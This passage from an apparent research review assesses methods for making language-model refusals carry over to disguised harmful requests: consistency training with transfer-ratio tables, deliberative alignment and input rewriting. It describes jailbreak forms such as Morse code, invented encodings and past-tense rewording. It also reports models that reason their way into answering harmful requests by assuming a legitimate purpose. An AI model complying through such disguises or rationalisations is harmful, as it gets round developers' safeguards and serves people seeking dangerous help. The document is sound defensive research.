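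This tests new content, because the harmful requests were new but the jailbreaks were of the same kind as in training. The second test is harder than the first because the attacking model could search for new wordings, but new wordings are not a new family of jailbreaks. The paper describes BCT as memorising surface forms, and the results against the attacking model are consistent with this. They don't show whether on-policy training would protect a model against, for example, requests in an encoding it had not been trained to refuse.

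### Four methods and five unfamiliar cues

The best test of whether consistency training transfers uses answer hints instead of harmful requests. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small models to ignore cues. A cue is text, such as "I believe the answer is B", that points to one answer to a multiple-choice question without giving evidence for it. They compared BCT and ACT with two newer methods. AttCT matches the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. RMCT uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the cued answer about as often with the cue as without it.

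Training used one type of cue, a suggested answer, on 1,213 questions. The test used new questions with that cue and with five other types, such as a misleading fact or a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation. The score covers questions that the model answers correctly without a cue, and gives the percentage on which a wrong cue changes its answer to the cued one. The transfer ratios follow from the published rates:

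| Model and method | Trained cue, before and after (%) | Five held-out cues, before and after (%) | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BCT | 49.0 → 11.6 | 54.6 → 42.1 | 0.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ACT | 49.0 → 24.1 | 54.6 → 47.9 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-2-2B, AttCT | 49.0 → 25.7 | 54.6 → 48.6 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B, RMCT | 49.0 → 9.1 | 54.6 → 28.2 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BCT | 55.5 → 35.0 | 42.1 → 42.1 | 0.00 |
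| Llama-3.1-8B, ACT | 55.5 → 23.6 | 42.1 → 32.6 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AttCT | 55.5 → 27.4 | 42.1 → 34.8 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMCT | 55.5 → 4.2 | 42.1 → 18.8 | 0.45 |

All four methods made the trained cue less effective, but they had less effect on the other cues. Six of the eight transfer ratios are between 0 and about a third, close to the ratio for refusals trained on one encoding at a time. RMCT did best on both models, but much of its lead on Gemma came from the model usually answering D, which makes it seem to resist any cue that names another letter.

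The averages also hide that training helped in some cases and hurt in others. BCT made Llama less likely to follow a planted earlier answer (58.0%, down from 75.1%) but more likely to follow an argument for a wrong option (74.3%, up from 50.9%). Long and colleagues' refusal training similarly protected against some encodings but made others more dangerous.

Even moving the trained cue could make the training fail. Every training prompt had the cue before the question. When Gupta and colleagues put cues at the end of the prompt instead, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of the cue's effect, and BCT made Llama slightly worse than it was before training. RMCT on Llama was the main exception. ACT's loss covers only the text after the cue, and hardly any text follows a cue at the end of a prompt, which would explain ACT's weakness there. Training BCT with cues in several positions made it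 work at the end too, but on Llama it halved the protection against cues at the front.

On questions a model gets wrong without a cue, a cue that names the right answer is useful, but training reduced the influence of these correct cues about as much as that of wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues tried two versions of BCT whose targets depended on whether the cue was right. Both preserved more of the influence of correct cues, but only by also preserving more of the influence of wrong ones.

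Developers want a model to ignore a pure change of form, such as Morse code, because it carries no information about whether a request is harmful. But context can properly change a reply, as when a user mentions being a pharmacist or says the question concerns a novel. A model trained to disregard whatever surrounds a request may also disregard context that matters, a risk Irpan and colleagues raise about their own methods.

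Gupta and colleagues also ran a control that the jailbreak experiments lack. They fine-tuned the models on the same answers with no cue in the prompts, so there was no cue to learn to ignore. This alone produced two thirds of BCT's improvement on the trained cue in Gemma, but it made Llama follow cues more. The equivalent for jailbreaks would be training on the plain requests and their refusals. Obidov and colleagues found that training on plain refusals alone protected chatbots against jailbreaks almost as well as training on a mixture that included jailbreaks, so plain refusals could account for a good part of BCT's apparent benefit.

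This experiment used two small models that gave one-letter answers, and it tested cues instead of harmful requests. Following a cue and answering a disguised harmful request may depend on different parts of a model. The experiment is still the only one of these to separate trained alterations from unfamiliar ones, and it gives no sign that consistency training generalizes more broadly than other training.

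### What the method assumes about the model

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to altered prompts as it responds to the clean prompt, even when that response is a mistake. A model that answers a dangerous request in plain English would learn to answer it in French too. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by training only on requests that the model already refused. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should train language models for consistency much more widely, but they cite an experiment in which consistency training made models that were deliberately built to be sycophantic (to tend to agree with the user) more sycophantic.

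Pres and colleagues write the general objective as:

ordinary training objective + λ × average consistency of the model's replies to related prompts

Here λ sets how much weight consistency gets. The first part of the objective prevents trivial solutions. Without it, a model could be perfectly consistent by giving every prompt the same refusal.

Qin and colleagues report the most encouraging results on real changes of form. Their version of consistency training uses translated requests, and it protected Llama-3-8B well in languages left out of training. But pretraining had already connected those languages with English, and in other experiments ordinary safety training also carried over well to new languages. So the result doesn't show that consistency training would protect a model against a form with weaker connections to English.

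### Teaching a model to reason about the rules

Deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI introduced with its o1 reasoning model, gives a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before replying. OpenAI describes four stages:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. Put the relevant safety rules in the model's system prompt, have it reason about a set of requests and reply to them, then delete the rules from the saved examples.
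3. Fine-tune the model on those examples, so that it learns to recall the rules and reason about them when nobody supplies them.
4. Use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning, with a reward model that can see the rules.

The second and third stages resemble consistency training, since the model learns to behave without the rules as it did with them. The on-policy study used a similar method for individual safety facts. The teacher model was given a fact, for example that toddlers shouldn't eat whole cherry tomatoes, and the student model was trained to mention the danger unprompted. On safety topics left out of training, this worked better than ordinary fine-tuning for two models and matched it for a third.

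One reason deliberative alignment might reach further than transformed copies is that it teaches the model a written policy. Example refusals fit many rules, including rules about wording, so a model trained only on them has to guess which rule the developer meant. OpenAI gives this as a cause of safety failures. A written policy against helping people commit fraud leaves less to guess, because it says what is forbidden and doesn't mention Spanish or Morse code.

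The other reason is that a reasoning model can decode a strange request before judging it. Many models seem to need this step. In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025), Wang and colleagues found that the refusal-trained models they tested could refuse unfamiliar attacks but did so unreliably.

OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. It also claims strong generalization but doesn't break this down by language or encoding, so the claim can't be used to calculate a transfer ratio. The comparison with GPT-4o doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the method, because o1 was also more capable and could reason before answering.

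The test attacks may also have been too easy. In the essay *on deliberative alignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that people had designed them against models that don't reason about safety rules, and he expects new attacks aimed at the reasoning itself. Attacks tailored to their target can be much more successful. In the on-policy study, a fixed set of jailbreaks succeeded against undefended models only 32–38% of the time, while an attacking model trained against each target succeeded about 97% of the time.

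### Where safety reasoning falls short

Reasoning alone does not make a model safe. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) studied models after further training on harmless reasoning tasks. Some then used their reasoning to justify answering plainly worded harmful requests that contained no jailbreak, for instance by assuming that the user had a legitimate professional purpose. The researchers traced this to a general increase in compliance and to reasoning that gradually made the request seem less harmful. A small amount of training in safety reasoning largely fixed the problem.

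This matters for transformed requests because a model must judge a message as well as decode it. It could translate a harmful request correctly and then reason its way to a harmless interpretation. An unusual form might make that easier, if the model takes the message for a puzzle or a language exercise.

Teaching a model rules can also leave gaps in what it handles safely. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) found that long lists of explicit rules pushed models towards matching requests against the list. The models refused more harmless requests and stayed vulnerable to dangers the list left out. Training on reasoning about varied cases reduced both harmful replies and over-refusal. A fixed list of rules seems to have much the same weakness as a fixed list of transformations, except that it misses subjects rather than forms.

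The language a model reasons in is a further difficulty. In Al Sahili's experiment with a model that reasons in the user's language, English examples alone gave about 63% as much improvement as examples with both the requests and the reasoning translated. Al Sahili suggests that a model faces a mismatch when it learns safety reasoning in English and then has to do it in another language, though this is an interpretation of one small experiment. A model that always reasoned in English might avoid the mismatch, provided it could still reply sensibly in the user's language.

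*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) treats it as an open question whether safety-trained models can reason robustly about safety in varied settings. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces unsafe behaviour in models trained to reason about safety back to their base models. If that is right, the training adds reasoning without removing the base model's unsafe behaviour, which could return whenever the reasoning goes wrong.

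### Rewriting the request first

A developer can also have every input rewritten in a plainer form. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues proposed targeting cases where a model handles one input safely but not another with the same meaning. Their guardrail rewrites an input into a structure that is easier to assess for safety. They report that it made models refuse significantly more harmful inputs without refusing too many harmless ones.

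If rewriting works, the safety training never has to cover the strange form. Suppose the rewriter correctly recovers a share r of the harmful requests in some form. Let a be the attack success rate for plain requests and b the rate when the model answers the strange form directly. If a failed rewrite leaves the model no safer than before, then:

attack success with rewriting = r × a + (1 − r) × b

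In an invented example, a is 3% and b is 60%. If a rewriter recovers 95% of requests in French, attack success falls to 5.9%. If it recovers only 30% of requests in a new code, the rate is 42.9%. In this formula, the rate depends on how often the rewriter recovers the request, not on how closely the code resembles forms used in safety training.

In Li and colleagues' decoding experiment, Gemma-7B wrote out each request in plain English before answering. This closed 28 points of the 31-point gap between its rates of unsafe replies in the invented form and in plain English, or about 90%, so r in the formula is about 0.9. The model had seen no refusals in the invented form, so that form was held out from safety training. The protection was far greater than what carried over between encodings in Long and colleagues' experiment.

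But Gemma had just practised reading the form on a large number of harmless examples. r could have been much lower for an encoding it had only read about. The result also covers only one small model and one invented form, and there is no matching count of harmless requests the model refused after decoding.

The protection then depends on whether the rewriter can read every form that the assistant can read. A developer might use a small model as the rewriter to save money, and the assistant would then understand forms that the rewriter doesn't. This is the same gap between capability and safety that Wei and colleagues identified, except that here it comes from the rewriter's limits. The gap can be harmful even for forms that the assistant reads poorly, because a model can comply with harmful requests in text that it reads too badly to pass a benchmark.

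The version of the request that the assistant receives also matters. If a guard judges the rewritten request but the assistant answers the original, any mistake by the rewriter lets the original through. If the assistant receives only the rewritten request, a failed rewrite usually produces a useless answer instead of a dangerous one. This is safer, but it spoils tasks that depend on the original form. For example, the assistant needs to see the original to help with a poem's rhythm or find the mistakes in a Morse code exercise.

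A rewriter can change a request's meaning too, as automatic paraphrases did fairly often in several earlier experiments. If it turned a question about how people once forged coins into a request for instructions, a history student would look like a criminal. The opposite mistake would make a dangerous request look innocent. Rewriting is therefore most trustworthy for translations and encodings, which have a definite plain version, and less so for changes of tense or purpose, where it may be unclear whether the plain version means the same thing.

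### Reach, cost and over-refusal

| Method | Evidence on forms or cues left out of training | Cost | Effect on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency training | Transfer ratios of 0 to 0.66 on answer hints; good results in most held-out languages with Qin and colleagues' version | Mostly in training, and higher for on-policy versions and RMCT | BCT caused many refusals of jailbreak-like requests when training included no harmless ones |
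| Safety reasoning | OpenAI reports strong generalization; in Al Sahili's experiment, English data gave about 63% of the gain from translated data | Special training data, and extra text before every reply | o1 refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-4o, but long rule lists can increase refusals |
| Input rewriting | Closed about 90% of the gap for one model and one invented form | An extra step for every request | Little over-refusal reported by Broomfield and colleagues; rewriting errors could add some |

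The rows come from different tasks and models, so the figures don't rank the methods. Consistency training has been tested most carefully, and the results are discouraging for unfamiliar alterations. Its clearest benefit is that the on-policy version can make a model safer with less damage to its other abilities. There is more reason to expect safety reasoning and rewriting to work on new forms, because both can bring a request back to the plain language in which refusals already work. But the evidence for them is much thinner, and neither has been tested on many encodings with some held out.

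How developers can use these methods also depends on when the extra computation happens. BCT and RMCT add computation only during training, though RMCT needs 256 sampled answers for every training question. Reasoning and rewriting add computation to every conversation, including the vast majority that contain nothing harmful. A developer could save money by applying them only to messages that look unusual. This would catch Morse code but miss a harmful request in the past tense, which looks like any other question about history.
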